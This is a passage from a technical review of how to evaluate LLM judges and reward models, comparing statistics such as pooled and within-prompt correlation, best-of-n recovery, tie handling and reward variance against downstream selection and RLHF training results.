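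The test applies the same standard to the judge and the people, so it avoids comparing a majority vote with single ratings. The kappa test in *Judge's Verdict* has a similar aim, but it compares average levels of agreement instead of checking item by item who is closer to the other raters. Calderon and colleagues applied their test to six LLMs on ten data sets. They found that some LLMs could replace annotators on some tasks, and that closed models such as GPT-4o generally did better than open ones.

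The annotators set the standard, so the test is easy to pass when they label poorly. If they all labelled at random, a judge that also labelled at random would agree with them as often as they agreed with each other, and with enough items it would pass. A developer should check that people agree on the clear cases before relying on the result. Even with careful annotators, a pass shows only that the judge can stand in for one of them on outputs like those in the test.

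## Experiments that pick the best of several answers

Because best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt, high pooled agreement can hide poor choices. Suppose a judge scores two answers to an easy prompt and two to a hard one:

| | Reference | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, answer A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Easy prompt, answer B | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Hard prompt, answer C | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Hard prompt, answer D | 0.3 | 0.4 |

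Over all four answers, Pearson's correlation is 0.92, because the judge and the reference both give the easy prompt's answers much higher scores. But the judge scores the worse answer higher on both prompts, so a developer who used it for best-of-2 would get the worse answer both times.

### Prompt averages and remainders

Landesberg separates the two kinds of agreement by splitting each score into two parts. For answer i to prompt x, the judge's score is

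S_xi = m_x + e_xi

where m_x is the judge's average score for the answers to that prompt and e_xi is the remainder. All the answers to a prompt share the same m_x, so it has no effect on which of them scores highest. Best-of-n depends only on the remainders. In the example, the judge's prompt averages are 0.85 and 0.35, exactly as in the reference, but all its remainders have the wrong sign.

The reference scores split in the same way. Remainders average zero within each prompt, so the covariance of the two sets of scores is the covariance of the prompt averages plus the covariance of the remainders. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

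pooled r = √(b_J b_R) × r_between + √(w_J w_R) × r_within

Here b_J and w_J are the shares of the judge's variance that lie between and within prompts, and b_R and w_R are the same shares for the reference. r_between is the correlation between the two sets of prompt averages, and r_within is the correlation between the scores after subtracting those averages. In the example, 96% of the variance lies between prompts for both the judge and the reference, so the pooled correlation is 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × (−1), or 0.92.

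### Recovery and top-1 accuracy

Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts on which the evaluator picks the best answer. If the best answer is one of k that tie for the evaluator's top score, it earns 1/k, as in the benchmark of Xin and colleagues. Recovery is the share of the possible gain over a random choice that the evaluator achieves:

recovery = (Q_judge − Q_random) / (Q_best − Q_random)

Each Q is the average reference score of the chosen answers. Recovery is 0% when the judge does no better than random choice, 100% when it always chooses the best answer, and negative when it does worse than random. Since regret is Q_best − Q_judge, recovery also equals 1 − (regret / possible gain).

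Landesberg's four answers with true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 show how far recovery can differ from a rank correlation.

| Judge's ranking, best first | Kendall's tau | Top-1 accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.68, 0.69, 0.70 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.70, 0.90, 0.69, 0.68 | 0.67 | 0 | −27% |
| All four tied | undefined (tau-b) | 0.25 | 0% |

The judge with a tau of 0.67 reverses only the top two answers, so it picks the second-best, which is worse than the average of the four. Top-1 accuracy can also mislead, because it counts choosing a slightly worse answer as a complete failure. If the best two answers had scored 0.90 and 0.89, choosing the second would have lowered the score by only 0.01.

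Over many prompts these extremes partly cancel. Landesberg shows that, for any number of answers n, recovery equals r_within if quality and the judge's errors follow normal distributions and there are no ties. When both sets of scores are rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an answer with judge score s has an expected quality of r_within × s. The highest of n judge scores is, on average, as large as the highest of n quality scores, so the chosen answer's expected quality is r_within times that of the best answer.

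### Moderate agreement, small gains

Landesberg's main experiment used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four answers each. Two answers came from Llama 3.3 70B with the same instructions, one from the same model with different instructions, and one from a larger Llama model. A GPT-5 judge scored each answer separately on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pooled correlation | 0.47 |
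| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 |
| Mean within-prompt tau-b | 0.26 |
| Pairs the judge ties | 66.5% |
| Accuracy on untied pairs | 67.6% |
| Half-credit accuracy | 55.2% |
| Top-1 accuracy | 31.6% |
| Recovery | 21.0% |

A random choice would have a top-1 accuracy of about 25%. A bootstrap over prompts gives a 95% range of 18.9% to 23.3% for recovery. Landesberg's figures imply an average quality of about 0.76 for random choice, 0.78 for the judge's choice and 0.85 for the best answer.

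Most of the pooled correlation came from the prompt averages. Between-prompt differences made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference's. By the formula above, within-prompt agreement contributed only √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27, or 0.06, of the 0.47. With the same prompt averages and variances, the pooled correlation would be about 0.41 if the judge's remainders were random, and only about 0.63 if they correlated perfectly with the reference's.

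Ties account for the gap between the two accuracy figures. The judge was right on about two thirds of the pairs it ordered, but it ordered only a third of all pairs. In a sample of 500 prompts, two or more answers shared the top score 99% of the time, so the final choice almost always involved some chance.

The tau-b of 0.26 is probably too high. The tie rates and accuracies imply a value of about 0.2 when the pair counts from all prompts are pooled. Averaging over prompts likely gives a higher figure because prompts where the judge ties all four answers drop out of the average.

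Some of the ties may have been harmless. In the reference, 16.1% of pairs tied, which is close to the share of pairs, one in six, that compare the two answers from the same model with the same instructions. If those answers were often identical, the judge was right to tie them.

Landesberg also had a deliberately bad answer to each prompt. Including it raised the pooled correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, accuracy on untied pairs from 67.6% to 88.2%, and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%. These increases came from the judge avoiding an obviously bad answer, which it did in 98.2% of the untied comparisons, and not from any improvement in separating good answers. Recovery is therefore as sensitive to the choice of candidates as any other statistic, and a developer should measure it on answers like those the judge will choose between.

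### Which statistic ranked five judges correctly

Landesberg repeated the test with five judges on 500 shared prompts. The half-credit column below is an estimate from each judge's tie rate and its accuracy on untied pairs.

| Judge | Pooled r | Within-prompt r | Pairs tied | Accuracy on untied pairs | Half-credit accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 25% | 76.5% | 70% | 69.4% |
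| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 60% | 77.7% | 61% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 58% | 74.8% | 60% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55% | 66.4% | 57% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 61% | 60.4% | 54% | 18.6% |

Accuracy on untied pairs ranks Claude Sonnet 4 first, although GPT-5.2 recovers far more of the possible gain because it ties much less often. Half-credit accuracy and pooled correlation both rank the five judges in the same order as recovery, but pooled correlation overstates how useful every judge is. Within-prompt correlation swaps Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 mini, whose recoveries are only four points apart, but it is within six points of recovery for every judge. Five judges on one set of prompts are too few to show which of these statistics predicts recovery best.

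Other results in the paper weaken the case for relying on any correlation. With GPT-5.2's scores as the reference, GPT-4.1 nano had a pooled correlation of 0.49 and a within-prompt correlation of 0.29, both slightly higher than Gemini's, but its recovery was 2%. In a pilot where all four answers came from one model, as they usually do in best-of-n, GPT-4.1 mini had a pooled correlation of 0.70, a within-prompt correlation of 0.29 and a recovery of 2.2%. The pilot had only 24 prompts, so that recovery is very uncertain.

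The pooled correlation is less inflated when most of the variance lies within prompts. Landesberg checked this on 512 mathematics problems, each with 32 answers marked right or wrong. Only 30% of the reference variance was between problems, and the pooled correlation of 0.38 was closer to the within-prompt value of 0.30. Recovery was 30%, as the normal model predicts.

Landesberg also estimates that a judge needs a half-credit accuracy of about 60% or a within-prompt correlation of about 0.42 to recover half of the possible gain in best-of-4, and 69% or 0.76 to recover three quarters. These estimates are rough. On the same curve, the main judge's within-prompt correlation of 0.27 corresponds to a recovery of about a third, but the judge recovered only 21%.

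The single-author study takes its main reference scores from an earlier pipeline and does not check them against the original human votes. The jump in pooled correlation from 0.47 for GPT-5 to 0.87 for GPT-5.2 is therefore hard to interpret. GPT-5.2 could be a better judge, or its preferences could happen to match the way the pipeline produced the scores.

### Asking the judge to compare answers

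Landesberg's GPT-5 judge scored the answers in 7,000 pairs separately and also compared them side by side. In the side-by-side comparisons, it could order the answers in most of the pairs to which it had given equal scores.

| Method | Pairs tied | Accuracy on untied pairs | Half-credit accuracy | Best-of-2 recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 75.2% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

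The pairs included 500 easy ones with a deliberately bad answer, which raised the results for both methods.

The evidence for best-of-4 is mixed. Landesberg combined the available comparisons by counting each answer's wins, and recovery rose from 20.7% to 51.3% on 3,741 prompts. But almost none of these prompts had all six comparisons, so some answers had more chances to win than others. In a stricter test with every comparison, separate scoring did better:

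| Judge | Prompts | Separate scores | All six comparisons | Comparisons with the same token budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

The figures are recoveries. Making all six comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. The samples are small, and Landesberg doesn't explain why GPT-5's separate scores recovered 79.8% here but only 21.0% in the main experiment. The result is therefore mainly a reason not to assume that the best-of-2 gains carry over.

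Counting wins can also bring ties back. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and prefers all three to D. Then A, B and C tie for first place with two wins each, although the judge never declared a tie. A win also counts the same whether the difference is large or small, so the count loses information that separate scores can keep. The number of comparisons also grows quickly. Scoring 16 answers separately takes 16 scores, but comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons.

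### Breaking ties after scoring

Rescaling the scores does not help with selection, because it leaves their order unchanged. When Landesberg rescaled the five judges' scores, the pooled correlation rose by 23% on average, but recovery fell by 0.3 points.

Adding the length of each answer to the calculation raised recovery by 2.6 points, because length broke many of the ties. Breaking ties at random leaves expected recovery unchanged, so length must have pointed to the better answer slightly more often than not, although Landesberg describes the gain as mechanical. Accuracy on untied pairs fell by 3.7 points, so a developer who tracked only that accuracy would have rejected a change that improved the choices. It probably fell because the untied pairs now included difficult ones that the judge had previously tied.

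A finer scale would probably not have helped much. In Landesberg's simulation, recovery was 57.6% with continuous scores, 54.9% with 20 levels and 40.8% with five. The GPT-5 judge already used about 20 levels, so the number of levels cannot explain most of its ties.

### Averaging the judge's output distribution

Li and colleagues removed nearly all of their video judges' ties by averaging the possible scores, weighted by probability. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared this averaging with the usual practice of keeping only the most probable score.

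Averaging was more accurate than taking the most probable score in 92 of 120 comparisons across four judges and several kinds of prompt. With separate scores from 1 to 9 and no written reasoning, it raised GPT-4o's half-credit accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%. Nearly all of the gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most probable scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the average picked the right answer in 72% of those. Random choice would have been right in 50%, so breaking the ties added 0.17 × 22, or 3.7 of the 4.0 points. By the same calculation, it added 6.7 of Llama's 7.1 points.

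Widening the scale to 1–99 did not have this effect. On that scale, GPT-4o's most probable scores tied on 20% of pairs, and its accuracy fell by 2.3 points. Asking for an explanation before the score reduced the benefit of averaging (from 4.0 points to 2.3 for GPT-4o), because the explanation usually left most of the judge's probability on one score.

These tests used pairs of answers. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* tested longer rankings of answers from 22 language models to each of 1,000 prompts. GPT-5 mini supplied a reference ranking without ties, and the table gives Spearman's correlation with that ranking.

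| Judge | Score from 1 to 10 | Probability-weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Selene-1 70B | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.40 | −0.15 |

Averaging improved three judges but made Qwen3's ranking worse than random, so a developer has to validate the averaged scores separately. A small classifier trained on Qwen3's internal activations reached a correlation of 0.46, so the activations did contain useful information.

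### Averaging repeated scores

Developers who cannot see a model's probabilities can ask for several scores and average them. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tested this on 1,753 prompts from RewardBench 2, each with one correct answer and three wrong ones. Averaging eight scores from GPT-5.4 reduced the share of prompts with a tie for the top score from 20.4% to 4.5% and raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%.

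Part of that gain depends on the tie rule, because Lail and Markham count any tie for first place as wrong. If every such tie were between the correct answer and one wrong answer, breaking ties at random would give 81.9% with one score and 83.8% with eight, so averaging would add only 1.9 points. If none of the ties included the correct answer, the gain would remain 9.8 points. A developer who breaks ties at random would probably see a gain somewhere between the two.

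Landesberg's test of repeated scoring also suggests that removing ties improves accuracy less than one would expect from the tie rates. Averaging five scores from the GPT-5 judge cut ties for first place from 99% to 29% of 500 prompts, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so many of the preferences that replaced ties were presumably little better than guesses.

Repeated scoring costs more, though not always by much. Lail and Markham got about 70% of the gain from the first three scores. Eight scores from the smaller GPT-5.4 mini reached 79.2% accuracy at 1.2 times the cost of a single score from GPT-5.4. Landesberg resampled only the top two answers when their scores were close, which kept most of the improvement with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

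### Predicting best-of-n results for reward models

Malik and colleagues ran the largest test of whether a benchmark score predicts best-of-n results. One language model with 8 billion parameters wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and each of 113 reward models chose among them. The prompts came from seven benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, factual questions, instruction following and general chat. For each reward model, they computed the language model's benchmark results using only the answers that reward model chose.

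The average score on RewardBench 2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average best-of-16 result. For most of the benchmark, the score is top-1 accuracy within a prompt, meaning the share of prompts on which the reward model ranks the one correct answer above three wrong ones. The test therefore closely resembles the intended use. The factuality questions predicted the results best, while the Ties questions and the questions on staying on topic predicted them less well. Malik and colleagues suggest that the seven benchmarks do not directly measure those last two skills.

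A correlation of 0.87 is strong, but the 113 reward models varied widely in quality, and separating good models from bad ones is easier than ranking the best few. The experiment also did not test whether tau-b or pooled agreement would have predicted the results equally well.

*You Only Judge Once* (2026) reports three statistics for reward models that judge answers about videos. In this paper, best-of-n accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model picks the best answer.

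| Reward model | Best-of-n accuracy | Pairwise accuracy | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 48.7% | 74.0% | 0.491 |
| Skywork-VL-Reward | 46.7% | 74.4% | 0.499 |
| R1-Reward | 44.8% | 68.4% | 0.496 |
| MM-RLHF-Reward | 36.6% | 67.0% | 0.352 |

IXC-2.5-Reward is best at picking the top answer but not at ordering pairs, although its differences from Skywork-VL-Reward are small. R1-Reward is only slightly more accurate on pairs than MM-RLHF-Reward but much better at best-of-n. Tau reflects this best-of-n difference better than pairwise accuracy does.

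Ties may be the reason. Without ties, tau is twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1, and three of the four models fit that formula to within 0.02. R1-Reward's accuracy implies a tau of 0.37, well below the reported 0.496. The two values would be consistent if R1-Reward tied about 10% of pairs and those ties were counted as wrong in the accuracy but not in tau-b. Giving half credit for ties would then raise its accuracy to about 73%, close to Skywork-VL-Reward's 74.4%. The two models' best-of-n results are also close.

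The gains from selection also depend on n. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had two LLM judges choose among 4 to 40 answers to medical and scientific questions. The chosen answers beat a single answer by 7.8 points on average with four candidates and by 17.2 points with 40. A larger language model did the final grading, using a checklist for each question. The judges were also built to score against such checklists, which probably made the choice easier than it would be with only a general instruction to pick the best answer.

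More candidates also give an evaluator more chances to overrate a bad one. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves a worst-case bound in which the loss from a given half-credit error grows with the number of candidates, n. Zhang and colleagues saw no decline in performance with up to 40 answers, but an evaluator validated on four answers per prompt may still make worse mistakes when it chooses among hundreds.

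## Experiments that train a policy with each reward model

Training is a harder test of an evaluator than best-of-n, because the policy's answers drift from the ones used for validation. The most direct way to find a useful statistic is therefore to train a policy with each of several reward models, measure how good the policies are, and check which statistic predicted the results. Each reward model requires its own training run, so most of these experiments cover fewer than 20 reward models.

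### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Evan Frick and colleagues established the design for these experiments in their 2024 paper *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, which introduced the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). They picked nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores and used each to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of chosen and rejected answers.

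1. Llama wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts.
2. Each reward model scored the answers. Its top answer became the chosen one, and the answer at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. The drawn ranks were the same for all nine reward models.
3. DPO trained a copy of Llama on the 8,000 pairs from each reward model.
4. The trained copies spent six days on Chatbot Arena with three unmodified Llama models, and visitors cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which.

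The table gives each copy's Arena score, along with its reward model's accuracy at telling right answers from wrong ones on five benchmarks.

| Reward model | Accuracy on right–wrong pairs | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 0.69 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 0.62 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.60 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.64 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.61 | 1189 |
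| None (the starting model) | | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 0.56 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 0.63 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 0.61 | 1172 |

The best policy would beat the worst in about 56% of votes. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the votes can distinguish the top of the table from the bottom, but not policies ranked next to each other. Four of the nine reward models produced no visible improvement.

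The two columns have a correlation of about 0.6. Accuracy on human preferences did better, and was the best predictor of all the statistics Frick and colleagues tried. They computed it from 16,038 earlier Arena votes, leaving out every pair that the voter called a tie. They report a correlation of 0.77 between the benchmark overall and trained performance.

Spearman's and Kendall's correlations had almost no predictive power, but they did not compare answers to the same prompt. They compared the human ranking of the 20 chatbots in the earlier votes with the ranking produced by each reward model's preferences. Such a ranking hides most mistakes on single answers. Suppose people prefer chatbot A to chatbot B 60% of the time, and a reward model makes random mistakes on 40% of pairs. It will prefer A in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, of pairs, so with enough pairs it still ranks A first. A reward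 model that makes mistakes on only 10% of pairs would prefer A in 58%. Both rank the chatbots correctly, but the first would give DPO many more wrong labels. The result is therefore no evidence against within-prompt tau-b, which Frick and colleagues did not test.

They tested a statistic that gives half credit for ties, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), on the right–wrong benchmarks, where they had 32 answers to each prompt. AUC is the probability that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one, with a tie counting as half, so it is the same as half-credit accuracy. Before computing it, they rescaled the scores for each prompt to run from 0 to 1, which removes some of the differences between prompts. AUC correlated with the Arena results more consistently across benchmarks than the other correctness statistics did. Statistics based on best-of-32 selection predicted the results less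 well, possibly because DPO never searches for new answers that the reward model overrates.

Judging reward models by their weak areas improved the predictions further. Frick and colleagues put the results for six categories of prompt, such as coding and mathematics, on a common scale and took a low quantile instead of the average. Suppose one reward model is half a standard deviation above average in all six categories, and another is 1.2 above in five but 2 below in mathematics. The second has a higher average, 0.67 compared with 0.5, but a lower minimum. With low quantiles, the correlation for accuracy peaked at 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any area during training.

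With nine reward models, though, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95, so the difference between 0.77 and 0.80 could easily be chance. The study also compared dozens of combinations of statistics and prompt categories, and a few of those would look good on nine data points by luck. DPO used only the order of the scores, so the experiment could not show whether the size of the gaps between them matters.

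### Ten reward models with known errors

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, replaced the voters with a reward model. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data but reversed a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as flawed versions of it, which gave 90 pairs. They optimized Llama-3-8B-Instruct against each reward model in two ways: best-of-1,280 sampling and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF.

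Their measure of success has the same form as recovery in best-of-n:

(Q_flawed − Q_start) / (Q_true − Q_start)

Each Q is a policy's average true reward. The value is 1 if optimizing the flawed reward gained as much as optimizing the true one, and 0 if it gained nothing.

Accuracy on RewardBench pairs had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with this measure for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. Wen and colleagues then collected five answers to each prompt and compared several statistics, including within-prompt tau-b. The table gives each statistic's Spearman correlation with the results.

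| Statistic | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatterjee's xi (a newer rank correlation) | 0.677 | 0.688 |
| Tau-b | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| Pearson's correlation | 0.663 | 0.685 |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.664 | 0.680 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Best-of-5 recovery | 0.666 | 0.670 |
| Pairwise accuracy, two answers per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Calibration error | 0.173 | 0.063 |

Tau-b's lead of 0.015 over accuracy means little. Wen and colleagues note that equal scores were rare, and without ties the two statistics carry the same information. The lead is also smaller than the variation they saw when they resampled the answers, as are most of the other gaps in the table. The exception is calibration error, which measures whether score differences match the preference probabilities implied by the Bradley–Terry formula, and which predicted almost nothing.

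The choice of test answers also affected how well accuracy predicted results. Accuracy predicted best-of-n results best when measured on pairs of a middling answer and a poor one, and PPO results best on pairs of a top answer and a middling one. Wen and colleagues explain that PPO pushes the policy further, so more of its answers rank near the top and the reward model has to distinguish good answers from very good ones. A validation set full of obvious failures would not test whether the reward model can make that distinction.

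For a fixed total number of answers, having more answers per prompt generally helped more than having more prompts, but it had no clear benefit for PPO when the number of human comparisons was fixed instead. A moderate penalty for drifting from the starting model also made PPO more predictable. In a follow-up experiment, this penalty raised the Spearman correlation for accuracy from 0.48 to 0.67, while a penalty twice as large gave 0.63.

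### Score gaps, ties and the speed of learning

Two reward models can rank every answer identically and still train a policy at very different speeds. In policy-gradient methods such as PPO, the size of each update depends on how far the answers' scores lie from the average for their prompt. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure these distances by reward variance, the variance of the scores over the answers that the policy gives to a prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between two random answers:

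reward variance = ½ × average of (r_A − r_B)²

The table shows five cases in which a policy gives four answers to a prompt. Three-way accuracy (acc_eq) counts a shared tie as correct.

| Reference scores | Reward model's scores | Three-way accuracy | Half-credit accuracy | Distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 100% | undefined | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4 | 0% | undefined | −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.3 |
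| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 33% | 50% | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 | 67% | 100% | −0.4, −0.3, 0.3, 0.4 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 | 67% | 100% | −0.015, −0.005, 0.005, 0.015 |

In the first row, the reward model has perfect three-way accuracy, but the policy learns nothing because no answer scores above the average. This does no harm, since the four answers are equally good. But when a developer combines results from many prompts, a reward model can have high three-way accuracy largely because of prompts like this one and still give little guidance on prompts where the answers differ in quality. In the third row, the reward model misses a real difference, and the policy again learns nothing.

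In the second row, the scores push the policy towards the fourth answer for no good reason. The Ties questions in RewardBench 2 test for this problem, but half-credit accuracy excludes such prompts.

The last two rows have the same order, so every rank statistic is the same for both. But the reward variance is 0.125 in one and 0.000125 in the other, a thousandfold difference. Razin and colleagues prove that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to

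V^(−1/3)

where V is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. If V is a thousand times smaller, this minimum is ten times longer. The proof builds on an earlier result that the gradient shrinks with the reward variance. On its own, that would not rule out a slow start followed by rapid progress. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives shrink as well, so the gradient cannot recover quickly.

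They also prove that a reward model's accuracy does not determine how quickly it improves the policy. In a simplified setting where training can adjust the probability of each possible answer separately, a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to improve the policy. Another gets nearly every pair wrong but improves the policy quickly, because it scores one very good answer far above the rest. For best-of-n, however, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, because selection depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers.

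Multiplying all the scores by a constant does not necessarily solve the problem. A reward model may use most of its range to separate fluent answers from gibberish and leave tiny gaps between the answers the policy gives. Some optimizers, including GRPO, divide by the spread of the scores for each prompt. This enlarges small gaps, whether they reflect quality or noise, but it can't create a gap where every answer ties.

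### Testing reward variance

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and used an existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from other models. They built a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true scores without reordering the scores. All the scores were on a common scale.

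| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Correct order, small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

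After one pass through the training prompts, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own answers and −0.51 for accuracy on other models' answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

The negative correlations depend heavily on the artificial sixth model, which has the highest accuracy and the lowest variance. The five ordinary reward models rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's answers, so they cannot show which of the two matters. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship between accuracy and results varies with the reward models in the comparison. The experiment does confirm that a perfect ranking is not enough for good training results. The choice of test data also matters in practice, because the ordinary reward model with the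 highest accuracy on other models' answers had the lowest on the policy's own, and reward models with that pattern were poor for training.

For the first couple of passes, training on one of the flawed reward models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, gains from the flawed reward models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed. The best reward model can therefore depend on how long the developer plans to train.

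### Matching the reward model to the policy

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. Razin and colleagues prove this for the simplified setting, then show it in experiments with four public reward models and several small language models from the Pythia and Llama families. The reward model that produced the highest true reward differed across language models. The least accurate of the four had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it raised its own scores the most, but without a matching gain in true reward.

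Malik and colleagues found a related problem when they compared RewardBench 2 scores with the results of PPO training. They trained Tulu 3 8B SFT, a Llama-based model, with each of 17 reward models and averaged each policy's results over nine tasks. The starting model averaged 54.1. A version trained by DPO on the same preference data as their reward models averaged 60.3, and most of the PPO policies came close to that. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies.

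The large exceptions were reward models that did not match the policy. Some of the highest-scoring ones were trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu but had different later training, and these often failed to improve the Tulu policy. Results also dropped when a reward model's training prompts came from a different source than the PPO prompts. With a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting policy, mismatched reward models still did worse than matched ones. Other reward model benchmarks also failed to predict these poor PPO results, although they too predicted best-of-n results well.

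Malik and colleagues do not establish why lineage matters. A reward model from another lineage may separate the policy's own answers poorly, which would fit the theory of reward variance. They advise copying the data and training method of a high-scoring reward model but starting from a model of the policy's own lineage. PPE's nine reward models came from several model families, so lineage may also explain some of the differences between its trained policies.

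The plateau in their results may be partly due to how they chose checkpoints, since they reported the best one for each reward model over a range of training settings. This is sensible if the developer can measure real quality during training, but it doesn't show how soon each policy would have deteriorated if training had continued.

### Over-optimization

Such deterioration is common when a policy keeps optimizing an imperfect reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton named it over-optimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). For best-of-n, they found that true reward follows the curve

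R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one, and α and β depend on the reward model. The true reward rises until d = α/(2β) and then falls. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain in true reward would be 0.90 at n = 16, peak at 1.00 near n = 150, and drop to 0.95 at n = 1,024 and 0.38 at n = 1,000,000.

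Accuracy would determine how much of the apparent gain is real if a reward model's errors were pure noise. Wen and colleagues work this out for a score equal to the true reward plus independent noise, where both follow normal distributions. The real share of the gain is

s = (variance of the true reward) / (variance of the true reward + variance of the noise)

They solve for the link with accuracy numerically, but a standard result for normal variables gives it directly:

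accuracy = ½ + arcsin(√s)/π

About 35% of the gain is then real at 70% accuracy, 65% at 80%, and 90% at 90%. Actual reward models did not follow this curve closely. Some led to much more over-optimization than others with similar accuracy, and in some cases the true reward fell as selection became stricter. Independent noise cannot cause such a fall, because a higher score would still always mean a higher expected true reward. The errors must have been concentrated in the answers that optimization favours, which average accuracy does not measure.

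Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, measured over-optimization directly for 14 reward models on mathematics problems. They generated 1,024 answers to each of 500 problems and used best-of-n to plot two curves against d: the true reward of the chosen answers and the reward model's own score. Their measure is

γ = (area between the two curves) / (area under the true curve)

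The measure is zero if the reward model's scores rise exactly as fast as real quality. It correlated strongly with the results of both best-of-64 and PPO, with r² above 0.7 for PPO. But it requires more than 500,000 scores per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a test that needs fewer scores and would predict the measure. They compared 16 designs for this test, and the table shows six of them. The last column is for a policy based on Mistral 7B.

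| Right answers | Wrong answers | Scoring rule | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from a GPT-4 without RLHF | Right answer scores higher | 0.03 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a random model | Right answer scores higher | 0.82 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from random models | Share of pairs in the right order | 0.85 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from random models | Right answer beats all nine | 0.94 |
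| Three, from random models | Three, from random models | Share of pairs in the right order | 0.89 |
| Three, from random models | Three, from random models | Every right answer beats every wrong one | 0.94 |

The first design fails partly because human-written solutions averaged 219 tokens and machine-written ones averaged 407, so a reward model can separate them by length without checking the mathematics. Wrong answers from a single model also gave unstable results, and rewriting one answer in several styles added little variety.

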